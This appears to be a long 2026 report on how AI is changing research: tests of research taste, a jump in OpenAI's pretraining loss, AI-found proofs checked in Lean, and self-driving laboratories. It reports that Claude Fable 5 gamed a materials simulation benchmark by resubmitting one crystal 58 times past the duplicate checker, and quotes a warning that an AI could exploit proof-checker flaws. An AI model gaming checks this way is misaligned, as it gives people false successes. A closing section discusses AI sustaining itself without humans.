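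The two tests also set different kinds of standard. *TasteVal* compares how much progress models and people make with the same computing power, so an unusually good choice of experiments can make up for an ordinary one elsewhere. A report has to be good enough in every respect. Suppose it needs a sound question, a correct analysis, a well-chosen main finding and clear writing, and a model gets each right 80% of the time. If the four were independent, the model would get all of them right in only 41% of its reports. A model could therefore choose experiments better than any expert and still fail to produce a report that Epoch AI would publish.

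Each test has limits. *TasteVal* has only eight tasks, and experts recruited for a test may do worse than they would on research they know well. Epoch AI's standard partly reflects the organisation's style and priorities, which its employees have had time to learn, so a good researcher from elsewhere might also fall short at first.

Anthropic argues that models could speed up research a great deal even if they never develop good taste. Paradigm-shifting ideas such as the transformer arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. If AI does that work, each person can direct far more of it. However, Anthropic reports that its staff already have far more ideas and projects than they can pursue. Choosing among them has become a bigger part of the job, which fits the weak-link argument. This bottleneck would disappear if AI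 also learned to choose well, and Anthropic thinks taste may be another skill that models lack for a while and then acquire. The rise in *TasteVal* scores supports this for choosing experiments, but there is much less evidence for choosing problems, where experts barely agree with one another.

### A sudden improvement in OpenAI's base models

If AI labour has already made research faster, newer models should be improving faster too. The most striking evidence that they are comes from Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a record of how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. The measure is the average of

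−ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

over a large amount of text. Researchers call it pretraining loss or log-perplexity, and lower is better. If a model gives the right token a probability of one half every time, its loss is 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), published by METR, fits two straight lines to the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on code from OpenAI's codebase that the models had not seen in training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, OpenAI gains as much in nine months as it previously did in more than five years. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the computing power and data used in training, predict a slowdown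 instead, because each further increase in computing power reduces loss by less.

Given the dates, AI is unlikely to have caused the initial break by helping researchers find better training methods. METR plotted the models by release date, and large training runs take months, so OpenAI must have settled on many of the methods behind an early 2026 model during 2025. Even at the start of 2026, the median OpenAI researcher made only modest use of coding agents, and in March agents completed only 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help. AI labour may have contributed more to the models released later in the year, when agents were running for more hours than people were working.

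The forum user gw offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026). OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, nicknamed Spud, as the result of two years of research coming together. OpenAI could have fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of discoveries by human researchers all at once, and then used the computing power it had built up. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this, but says that any other explanation should have to be more convincing.

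Broader measures of ability support gw's caution. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its Capabilities Index has risen at a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Neither this index nor METR's own, called MCI, has a break like the one in OpenAI's loss data. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that this is because models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, so one that predicts text better does not necessarily gain as much from reasoning at length. METR offered the hypothesis in a note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual research.

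Loss also does not depend on reinforcement learning, the important later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. An earlier acceleration happened mainly at that stage. Epoch AI found that progress on its index sped up by 90% in April 2024, around when AI companies began to concentrate on reasoning models and reinforcement learning. AI wrote very little of Anthropic's code until the following year, so human researchers evidently produced a sharp acceleration by changing methods. If OpenAI refocused on pretraining in 2025, a sudden fall in loss would be the natural result, whoever did the research.

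Pachocki expects AI's largest effects on pretraining to come later. He thinks AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances as soon as 2027, as it already has in mathematics. To tell whether AI labour is speeding up progress in pretraining now, outsiders would first need to know how much computing power OpenAI used to train each model. If loss fell much faster than the extra computing power can explain, better methods must account for the difference. OpenAI would then have to compare how quickly similar research teams find such methods with and without agents.

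## Mathematics after the AI proofs of 2026

Mathematics avoids most of the delays that slow AI research. Proving a theorem doesn't require a laboratory, patients or a three-month training run, so more thinking should lead fairly directly to more results. If copies of AI can make human researchers obsolete in any field, pure mathematics should be among the first.

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a language model had solved a fairly famous open problem for the first time (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Less than six months later, on 6 October, the company released 722 manuscripts with solutions to 372 major problems. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, wrote that if the proofs held up, theoretical computer science had made more progress in 24 hours than in the previous three decades. He added that the AI had solved fewer than 10% of the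 problems OpenAI gave it, so it must have failed on more than 3,000.

### How a computer checks a proof

Mathematicians normally accept a proof after enough experts have read it, but even careful readers miss mistakes. Lean, a proof assistant dating from 2013, checks proofs by computer, as the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains. The author writes every step in a formal language. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows from the definitions, the rules of logic or theorems that Lean has already checked.

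To prove in Lean that two even numbers have an even sum, an author first defines a number as even if it equals k + k for some whole number k. If a = k + k and b = m + m, then a + b = (k + m) + (k + m), which has the required form. A person would accept that at a glance, but a Lean proof also needs the rules of addition that allow the terms to be rearranged.

Once Lean has checked a proof, readers no longer have to trust its author, who might be a famous professor or an AI model that often makes things up. They still have to trust the checker, and *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) stresses that experts must compare the theorem in Lean with the one they care about. If someone defined "even" so that no number qualified, Lean would accept a proof that every even number is larger than a million.

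The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is 17 million lines of Lean, was a severe test of the method. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out the evidence that convinced them within a day. The statement of the hypothesis came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had already vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that it proves exactly the Mathlib statement, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that one of these checkers checked the whole proof in 28 minutes.

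Checkers can have bugs too. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports that AI models became very good at finding these bugs in 2026, including some in Lean's kernel. One of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, which Breitner built, comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson warned that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit Lean's remaining flaws, though he saw no sign of this. By then nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, though several without one had failed.

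Copies are far more useful when their work can be checked automatically. At OpenAI, agents that frequently fail save little work if people need hours to find their mistakes. In mathematics, a company can run thousands of copies and keep only the proofs that Lean accepts, even if almost all the copies fail. Copies that share a blind spot may all miss the same idea, but Lean will reject a false proof even if every copy judges it correct.

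### Five problems and who solved them

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how prime numbers thin out as numbers get larger. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the standard estimate is off by only about 38,000. The hypothesis implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the upper limit, which is a million when the limit is a trillion.

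Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been drawn to the Riemann hypothesis since his student days. By his account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. So a person chose the problem and directed the work, while AI supplied at least one essential idea and presumably wrote almost all of the code.

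The conjecture that Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009 implies that, to answer yes-or-no questions about random data, an ordinary computer does not usually need to read the data vastly more times than a quantum computer does. David Turturean found a proof using a research system built at the startup Physical Superintelligence and an unreleased Anthropic model, according to *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* by Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026). The four colleagues, from MIT and Stanford, then worked to understand the proof with help from Anthropic's public models and wrote an explanation in four main steps. They accepted a weaker numerical bound to make the ideas clearer.

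In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Aaronson gives two reasons to believe the result: it has a Lean certificate, and human experts have understood it. He was disappointed that people hadn't proved it first, and thinks they very likely would have, given some more years.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis is about a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has n yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions, each involving three of them, and asks whether any set of answers satisfies every condition. Trying every possibility takes 2<sup>n</sup> attempts. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi conjectured in 1999 that every method needs at least 2<sup>cn</sup> steps, for some fixed c above zero. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, describe OpenAI's faster algorithm, whose running time is governed by

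2<sup>O(n × log log n / √log n)</sup>

The fraction that multiplies n eventually falls below any fixed c, which refutes the hypothesis, but it falls very slowly. With natural logarithms and no constant factors, it is 0.71 for a million variables and still 0.36 for 10<sup>100</sup>, so the result matters more for theory than for solving puzzles in practice.

Lean checked a slightly weaker version of the result. Anthropic soon released its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and reports that its model found the core algorithm with no human input. Human researchers Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali then quickly posted simpler proofs, and OpenAI arranged for Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams to study the original. Theorists also have to revisit the many results that assumed the hypothesis was true.

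When a globe turns, every point on its axis stays on the axis. The invariant subspace problem is whether every linear transformation of a certain well-behaved kind on an infinite-dimensional space must similarly keep some smaller part of the space within itself. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that an internal Anthropic model found a transformation that does not, so the answer is no. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers. Anthropic posted the proof on 2 December as a five-page paper under Claude's name.

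In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a new method for finding minimum spanning trees, which they developed using GPT-6.2 Astra, a model already on the market. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Computer scientists previously had a method that took almost the ideal amount of time, and a faster one that relied on random choices. The new method achieves the ideal time without randomness. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes the three researchers' statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". They checked the proof carefully, then simplified and clarified it. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had once spent about two years on the same problem.

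People had asked all five questions long before AI answered them. For finding proofs, though, AI has clearly passed Cotra's threshold of adequacy, since it can make some progress alone. It may also have passed parity, because if OpenAI's October release outdid three decades of human work, losing the AI would cut the supply of solved problems more than losing the mathematicians would. AI has not shown supremacy, because Alpöge's guidance seems to have helped.

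People may have matched AI even on the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous problem in mathematics. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil released a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Williams reports that Masullo had shown it to other mathematicians months earlier and that they are still working through it.

Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, describes a result that convinced him that AI can do more than search through more possibilities than people can. The problem is to find how many colours are needed to paint a flat plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey used a network of 1,581 points to show that four are too few. When Gasarch heard that OpenAI had ruled out five, he assumed that its AI had found a larger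 network. Instead, it had proved that any painting with five colours would imply another one with a more regular structure, and then that no such regular painting exists. Mathematicians had studied regular colourings before, but nobody had used them to settle the question for all colourings.

### Dozens of agents on one proof

Two long proofs show how well copies can work together when a computer checks all their work. In September, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved on paper in the 1990s. Dozens of agents under one researcher wrote it in 11 days, as Anthropic reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026).

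In October, Axiom Math announced a similar version of the classification of finite simple groups (*Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, 2026). These groups are the building blocks of finite symmetries, much as primes are the building blocks of whole numbers. The human proof fills about 15,000 pages. Dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, converted it in 24 days. The agents also found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

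Such work is unusually easy to divide among agents. A long proof consists of thousands of smaller claims. Once someone has stated a claim in Lean, one agent can prove it while others assume it and work on the parts that depend on it. They don't need to read one another's proofs, because Lean checks them. This is an example of what Trammell calls parallelization technology, which determines how many researchers can usefully work at once.

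Both projects started from proofs that people had already found, so the agents had a plan they could divide among themselves. Without an outline of the proof, nobody knows which smaller claims it will need. Neither company repeated its project with one agent or a thousand, so we can't tell from the results how much each extra copy helped.

Work on new proofs also seems prone to duplication. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about how hard certain algebraic calculations are. Aaronson thought the techniques looked similar. The second proof gave a somewhat different bound but added much less than a solution to another problem would have. The two companies' refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis overlapped in the same way.

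### Answers without understanding

William Thurston, a leading twentieth-century geometer, argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that proofs are only part of what mathematicians produce. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) recalls that Thurston wanted to ask "How do mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics?" instead of asking what mathematicians accomplish.

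Thurston had seen the effect of proving theorems faster than explaining them. In the essay, he says that early in his career he proved a string of striking results about foliations, a topic in geometry. Other mathematicians then began to leave the subject, and some warned students away because he was "cleaning it out". He later put more effort into sharing his way of thinking.

In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish two things people expect from a proof. A logical proof establishes that a statement is true, and a machine can check it. An intelligible proof gives people ideas they can grasp, pass on and use elsewhere. The two usually came together because nobody could write a very complicated logical proof without understanding its main ideas. AI can now produce a logical proof without an intelligible one. Understanding without a complete logical proof also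 causes trouble, and critics once complained that Thurston's own work lacked complete proofs.

The Riemann hypothesis is the extreme case. Alpöge tried to produce a readable version of the proof, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take 68 years to read at ten pages a day. He called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026). In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao ranked three of Alpöge's recent results by how well people had digested them. A result about idealised fluids came first because it has a human-readable proof, and the Riemann hypothesis came last.

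If the purpose of mathematics is human understanding, explanation is a bottleneck. Aaronson expects people to need years to reconstruct the ideas behind the Riemann proof, because human mathematicians "move only at biological speeds". More copies of an AI could suggest explanations, but people would still have to learn the ideas themselves.

If the aim is only to establish truths, AI can carry on without waiting for mathematicians to understand its earlier results. In October, OpenAI proved that computers can multiply two n × n tables of numbers in roughly n<sup>2.25</sup> steps, where the method taught in schools takes n<sup>3</sup>. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that seven weeks later OpenAI proved that no method can do substantially better. The company's AI produced this second proof long before mathematicians could have absorbed everything in the October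 release.

If the product of mathematics is human understanding, as Thurston argued, then removing every human would reduce output to zero, and AI could never reach even adequacy. But this follows from the definition, and it protects researchers' jobs less than it seems to. People would still have to do the understanding, as they do the listening at a concert, but AI could write the explanations. Universities could end up with many students of mathematics and very few professional researchers.

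AI already helps with explanation. Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture for much of her career, found OpenAI's proof impossible to read without AI help. In messages published in Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), she said that OpenAI's model Astra had answered her question about one construction by combining claims from all over the paper. Blanc and colleagues also used AI to understand the proof they explained. Neither case shows that AI can explain new mathematics well by itself, since experts asked the questions and judged the answers.

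Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, thinks good explanations will remain harder to check than proofs. He wants mathematicians to give more credit for a "motivated explanation", one that shows readers how they could have thought of an idea themselves. Such an explanation may begin with a simple but wrong approach, show where it fails, and introduce a new definition only once the reader can see why it is needed. Companies can generate thousands of proofs and filter them with a program, but no program can certify that an explanation worked, so they would need people to read the explanations.

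### What is left for mathematicians

Some mathematicians think AI companies have neglected a duty to explain their proofs. Sophie Huiberts argues that anyone who proves a theorem must say which steps are new and, where possible, improve on earlier explanations. In *This is normal bad work*, Huiberts (2026) finds OpenAI's October papers poor by that standard, criticising their missing credit, unpolished writing and errors serious enough to justify retraction. When OpenAI later solved two major problems in her field, optimisation, she called it inevitable but also "the end of an era" in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*.

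People also still choose which questions to work on. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) notes major AI-driven results in all areas of mathematics, many of them related to questions Kalai had posed or studied. Mathematicians built up that stock of open problems over decades, and AI is now using it up quickly. As it shrinks, people who can ask good new questions should become more valuable, unless AI learns to ask them too. The tests of research taste at AI companies suggest that this ability would be hard to measure, because experts disagree so much about which questions are good.

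Building theories may matter even more. Tao's first impression was that the Riemann proof draws on the full power of the Langlands programme, a web of connections between number theory and other fields that mathematicians have developed since the 1960s. In March he had told an interviewer that people prize such problems partly because solving them should require new mathematics or an unexpected connection. Williams says the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to tell whether it contains such ideas. But AI can invent unfamiliar tools. Moshkovitz describes the central construction in the Unique Games proof as "alien craziness", though she still suspects that a more natural proof exists.

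She can imagine a future that is "heavenly" for people with vision and creative ideas, which AI could help them check and carry out. Tao is trying to work that way. In *An experimental AI-math challenge* (2026), he set other mathematicians a problem designed to use AI to deepen human understanding rather than replace it. Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, quotes Alpöge as saying that he has lost "a principal guiding light" but believes he has seen the dawn of something far greater across science. The blogger Alberto Romero writes that mathematicians are watching their field die.

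None of these writers gives figures on jobs, hiring or student numbers. The largest results are less than three months old, and universities mostly hire and admit students once a year, so any effect would barely show yet. But some researchers have already lost projects. Aaronson says some experts and graduate students had built their whole research programmes around trying to prove his conjecture.

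Careers in mathematics have long depended on new proofs. Sanderson gives the example of Timothy Gowers, who spent about half his working time for five years editing a guide to modern mathematics. Gowers said that winning the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had made him freer to take on such work. Graduate students who want a university post do not have that freedom. If universities keep rewarding proofs above all, young mathematicians will have to compete at the task where AI has advanced most.

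## Robot laboratories and the physical work of research

Lean can check a proof on a computer, but a chemist has to test a recipe for a new material by making it. Copies of an AI could write a million such recipes in a day. To find out which ones work, a person or a machine would still have to weigh the powders, heat them and measure the result. In such fields, the value of copying depends on how much of this physical work machines can do and how long each experiment takes.

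### How a self-driving laboratory works

In ordinary laboratory automation, machines carry out experiments that people have chosen, while in a self-driving laboratory software also chooses the experiments. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes a cycle in which software predicts the results of possible experiments and selects some of them, robots carry these out, and instruments measure the results. The software then updates its predictions and selects the next batch. King traces this design to Eve, a robot that searched for drugs in the 2010s.

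Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company in Boston, and OpenAI connected such a laboratory to GPT-5. They wanted a cheaper recipe for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with the contents of broken-open bacteria instead of living cells. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe the procedure in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. GPT-5 designed experiments for plastic plates with 384 tiny wells, each plate holding 78 different mixtures in four copies, plus controls. A program rejected any design that the robots could not carry out. The robots then dispensed the ingredients and usually kept the plates at 30 °C for 20 hours. The protein glows, so an instrument measured the brightness of each well to determine how much protein the mixture had made. GPT-5 analysed the results, wrote a notebook entry and designed the next round.

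The laboratory tested about 36,000 mixtures in six rounds over six months. The cost of a gram of protein fell from $698, the best published figure, to $422, and the yield per litre rose by 27%.

People did more of this work than the term "self-driving" suggests. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the instructions for the instruments, prepared and loaded the ingredients, and bought new ones that GPT-5 suggested. When GPT-5 noted that copies of the same mixture gave very different results, the staff diluted some ingredients and reformulated others so that the robots could dispense them accurately. Before the fourth round, they also improved the bacterial extract and the DNA. In that round, GPT-5 also gained web access, data analysis tools and a paper describing the previous best recipe. Results improved sharply, but nobody can tell how much each change contributed.

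The cost of a litre of the mixture fell from $1,676 to about $1,280, but about five sixths of that saving came from using less extract and DNA. The robots added the same amount of both to every mixture, so GPT-5 did not find this saving by varying them. It did find cheaper combinations of the other ingredients that still gave a high yield. When tested on twelve other proteins, one of its best recipes made easily visible amounts of only six, so the result may not apply to everything a laboratory wants to make.

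By Cotra's test, this laboratory has not reached adequacy, because without people it would stop when the ingredients ran out.

### Where the time goes

Six rounds of waiting 20 hours for the proteins to form add up to five days, less than 3% of the six months, so biology was not the main delay. More robots, better preparation and fewer interruptions could have made the project much faster.

*La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a 128-hour campaign in a robot chemistry laboratory, in which an AI agent tried to raise the yield of a reaction by changing ingredients, light and timing. The equipment was in use for only 34 of those hours. Most of the idle time was nights and a 45-hour stop to prepare hardware. The agent's own work took two hours and 16 minutes, so an infinitely fast agent would have saved less than 2% of the total time. If the equipment had run without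 a break, the campaign could have finished nearly four times as fast.

The agent reached a yield of 58.8% in 23 experiments, while a campaign directed by people reached 70.9% in 50. The agent's campaign used less material and cost 13% less overall, although running the AI cost more than the chemicals.

In a study of catalysts by Andrew Cooper's group, which Möller and colleagues cite, people spent 34.7 hours reasoning about 160 experiments, while an AI model spent about one hour. Yet the AI campaign completed experiments only twice as fast. The human team also found a better catalyst, because the model kept trying a narrow range of mixtures.

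Thinking time matters much more when experiments are quick. *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (2026) describes a project in which an agent ran 151 experiments on magnetic resonance equipment in 20.8 hours, about one every eight minutes. A physicist who needed an hour to think between experiments would have taken more than seven times as long.

Cell cultures can take weeks to grow. Suppose a biologist is developing a liquid for growing a certain type of cell. The liquid needs six ingredients, and the biologist adds them one after another, testing four versions of each. Each test takes three weeks, and the biologist needs another week to analyse the results and plan the next round. The table shows how long the project takes with different numbers of bioreactors, the vessels in which the cells grow.

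| Equipment | A week of thinking per round | Instant thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bioreactor | 96 weeks | 72 weeks |
| 4 bioreactors | 24 weeks | 18 weeks |
| 4,096 bioreactors | 4 weeks | 3 weeks |

With four bioreactors, the biologist can test all the versions of an ingredient at once. With 4,096, the biologist can test every combination of all six ingredients in one round. Instant thinking saves a quarter of the time in each row, however many copies of an AI do the thinking, while extra equipment makes the project up to 24 times as fast.

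Better thinking can also reduce the amount of equipment the project needs. If an AI could correctly rule out two of the four versions of each ingredient in advance, only 64 combinations would remain, and the project would need 64 bioreactors instead of 4,096. But it would still take three weeks. To go faster, the biologist would have to predict the result without growing the cells, or find an earlier sign of success.

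### More experiments, better choices and prediction

Laboratories already run many experiments in parallel. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes a team that tested 30 catalysts in two hours. It also describes a robotic facility at Carnegie Mellon University with more than 80 major instruments. Laboratories can also run more experiments at once by making each one smaller. All 4,096 combinations in the example would fit on 53 of Ginkgo's plates if the cells could grow on them.

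As in AI research, however, small experiments can mislead. In Ginkgo's project, the mixture with the lowest cost per gram made about ten times as much protein per litre in a test tube as in a plate, probably because tubes let in more oxygen. Another mixture matched the first in a tube but made more than twice as much as the first in a plate, so researchers who relied on plates alone could have chosen the wrong recipe.

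It is less clear that today's AI chooses laboratory experiments well. Möller and colleagues cite a study in which researchers secretly replaced an AI agent's results with randomly shuffled ones. The agent did about as well as before, so it had been relying on what it already knew and learning almost nothing from the experiments. Adding a statistical method for choosing the next experiment fixed much of the problem. Möller and colleagues use one such method, Bayesian optimisation. It estimates the result of each untried experiment and how uncertain that estimate is, then favours experiments that look promising or would provide the most information.

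Neither expert chemists nor language models yet have a high success rate at making new materials. *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (Bassen, Bunstine and colleagues, 2026) compared recipes written by each. Recipes from both groups succeeded 71% to 83% of the time for known materials, but only 14% to 22% of the time for unknown ones. A laboratory that replaced its chemists with copies of such a model would have many more recipes to try, but most of those for new materials would fail.

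Simulation can filter ideas before anyone enters a laboratory, but it answers only some questions. The startup Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench* tested whether seven AI models could find new insulating materials to keep stacked computer chips cool. In simulations, the models found more than 500 previously unknown materials that looked stable and useful. They also had to explain how to make each one, but a language model following experts' criteria judged only one of the recipes plausible. That grader may have rejected some recipes that would work, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. Even so, the simulations could show whether a material would be stable, but not how to make it.

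Some models also exploited weaknesses in the simulation. Claude Fable 5 submitted one material 58 times by describing larger and larger blocks of the same crystal, which the duplicate-checking program did not recognise as the same material. Copies can run millions of such simulations, and the more they run, the more false successes a flawed program will let through. False successes are harder to produce when the material has to be made in a real furnace.

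AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, is the best case for replacing experiments altogether. Measuring one shape could take a researcher months or years. King notes that AlphaFold's database now has predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and biologists can often use them instead of measuring. But AlphaFold learned from measured structures that researchers had been depositing in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, since 1971, and most questions in biology and chemistry have no archive like it.

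Robot laboratories could build such archives much faster than people did. Ginkgo's project produced almost 150,000 data points in six months, which Smith and colleagues consider enough to train an AI by reinforcement learning. Research in a field might then consist mainly of measurement for the first few years, after which predictions could replace many of the experiments. That would work best for properties that a machine can measure quickly and consistently. An archive of how materials behave after twenty years of use would take much longer to build.

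### Skills that nobody has written down

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but cannot fully state, such as how a powder should look before it goes into the furnace. A model trained on published papers misses much of it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) mentions a 2025 study in which AI models answered questions about a field well but were not reliably competent in the laboratory.

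In a separate experiment, Möller and colleagues had their agent search for a liquid whose drops would lie flatter on a surface, using a camera to measure the angle at the edge of each drop. A light behind the drop had moved slightly, so the software sometimes could not find the edge. The agent's program recorded each failed measurement as the worst possible angle, which steered the search away from the most promising mixtures. The agent later worked out that it should treat failures as missing data, but a person in the laboratory noticed that the light had moved. Copying the agent would not have supplied that information, because every copy would have had the same measurements.

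At A-Lab in Berkeley, California, robots mix, bake and X-ray new materials day and night. The laboratory runs experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026). When a rack jams or a sample spills, the system messages a graduate student, who checks the cameras and tries to fix the problem from bed. Interpreting the results has also caused problems. In 2023 the laboratory's researchers reported in *Nature* that it had made dozens of new materials in days, but they had to correct the paper after other scientists questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims.

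AI is beginning to handle some of these exceptions. In *Autonomous adaptive spectral analysis with an LLM agent for self-driving laboratories* (2026), the standard analysis failed for 20 of 203 measurements. An AI agent recovered 16 of them by adjusting the analysis within set limits, and it declined to give a value for the other four. If a person would otherwise have to look at every failure, the agent would cut those interruptions by 80%.

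Bai, Zhao and colleagues, in *Self-Building Labs*, go further by having an agent develop the robot skills that a new experiment needs. The agent builds a simulation of the laboratory and practises there, then refines its movements on the real equipment after people approve the plan. In one case it learned to insert parts by feeling resistance, because its cameras were not precise enough. The team then used the system to make quantum dots, tiny crystals that glow, in a 96-well plate. The robots worked through 19 stages, but one step still took eight hours at 60 °C.

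Robots could make tacit knowledge easier to pass on. A technician may need years to learn a delicate technique, and the next technician has to learn it again. A robot skill is software, so a laboratory could copy it to other robots of the same kind, though small differences between machines may require some relearning. The benefits of copying would extend to physical as well as intellectual work if reusing skills reduced the engineering work and human help that new experiments require, but Bai and colleagues have yet to test whether it does.

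### Whether research comes before other work

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that AI will automate much of the ordinary economy before it can fully automate research. Their main argument is that scientists' work involves much more than reasoning. They judged that only six of the 14 tasks on a US government list for medical scientists can be done by abstract reasoning alone, including only one of the five most important. The others include handling toxic materials safely and preparing tissue samples.

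An AI able to do all of that would need to see well, handle objects skilfully, work with colleagues and finish long projects. Erdil and Barnett argue that by then it could do most other jobs too. Companies would also have more reason to automate those jobs than research, because the United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. Erdil and Barnett estimate that research accounts for only about a fifth of the growth in US output per hour since 1988.

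Their list is rough evidence, because they made the judgements themselves and excluded some tasks, such as planning studies, that need little physical work. AI agents have also become much better at long computer projects since 2025. In mathematics, the order has been the reverse of what they predicted, with AI solving famous problems while people still do most ordinary jobs.

The argument is stronger for laboratory work. A robot that could do everything a biologist does at the bench could probably also cook, clean and stock shelves. But a laboratory does not need such a robot if it can rearrange its work around simpler machines. Ginkgo's carts, for example, each hold one instrument and a robot arm, and a track carries plates between them. Specialised equipment could therefore automate some kinds of experiment long before general robots are ready, while leaving unusual experiments to people.

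Erdil and Barnett also cite an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing. If reasoning and laboratory equipment combined in the same way and counted equally at the start, unlimited reasoning would make research about five times as fast. Nobody has shown that the manufacturing estimate applies to laboratories. A fivefold speed-up would be very large for medicine or materials science, but far smaller than the growth in the number of AI researchers.

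### Robots, repairs and the supply chain

Every robot laboratory depends on factories, mines and power stations that people run. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics, discuss when AI could run all of this itself. They call AI self-sufficient if it could maintain its hardware and keep increasing its own population after every human had died. Cotra thinks AI is more likely than not to reach that point within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

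Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about robots. Cotra believes that poor control software limits today's humanoid robots more than their bodies do, so better AI would quickly make existing designs useful. Lee thinks the bodies are a serious problem too. Human hands have many touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it, and a human body can work for decades, partly because it heals. A robot that had to go back to the factory every week would not be worth using for most jobs. Lee has also seen simpler machines spread slowly. Six years before the debate, he thought sidewalk delivery robots were about to appear everywhere, and they still have not.

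Cotra thinks AI would need millions of robots, while Lee talks of 100 million or a billion. Cotra says companies now make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids a year. If they made 10,000 this year and doubled production annually, they would have built about ten million after ten years and 100 million a little over three years later. With steady doubling, even a hundredfold difference in the number needed delays the date by less than seven years. Most of the gap between Cotra's and Lee's forecasts must therefore come from when production of good, durable robots starts doubling and whether it keeps doubling.

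Lee's other main argument concerns tacit knowledge. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart chip production. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know which settings a particular machine needs and what goes wrong when those settings aren't used. Cotra replies that chip companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on this knowledge, and that more capable AI could rediscover the rest by trial and error. Laboratory evidence gives each of them some support. Bai and colleagues' agent learned a delicate movement through practice, but practice takes machine time, and a mistake in a chip factory can cost far more than a spilled vial.

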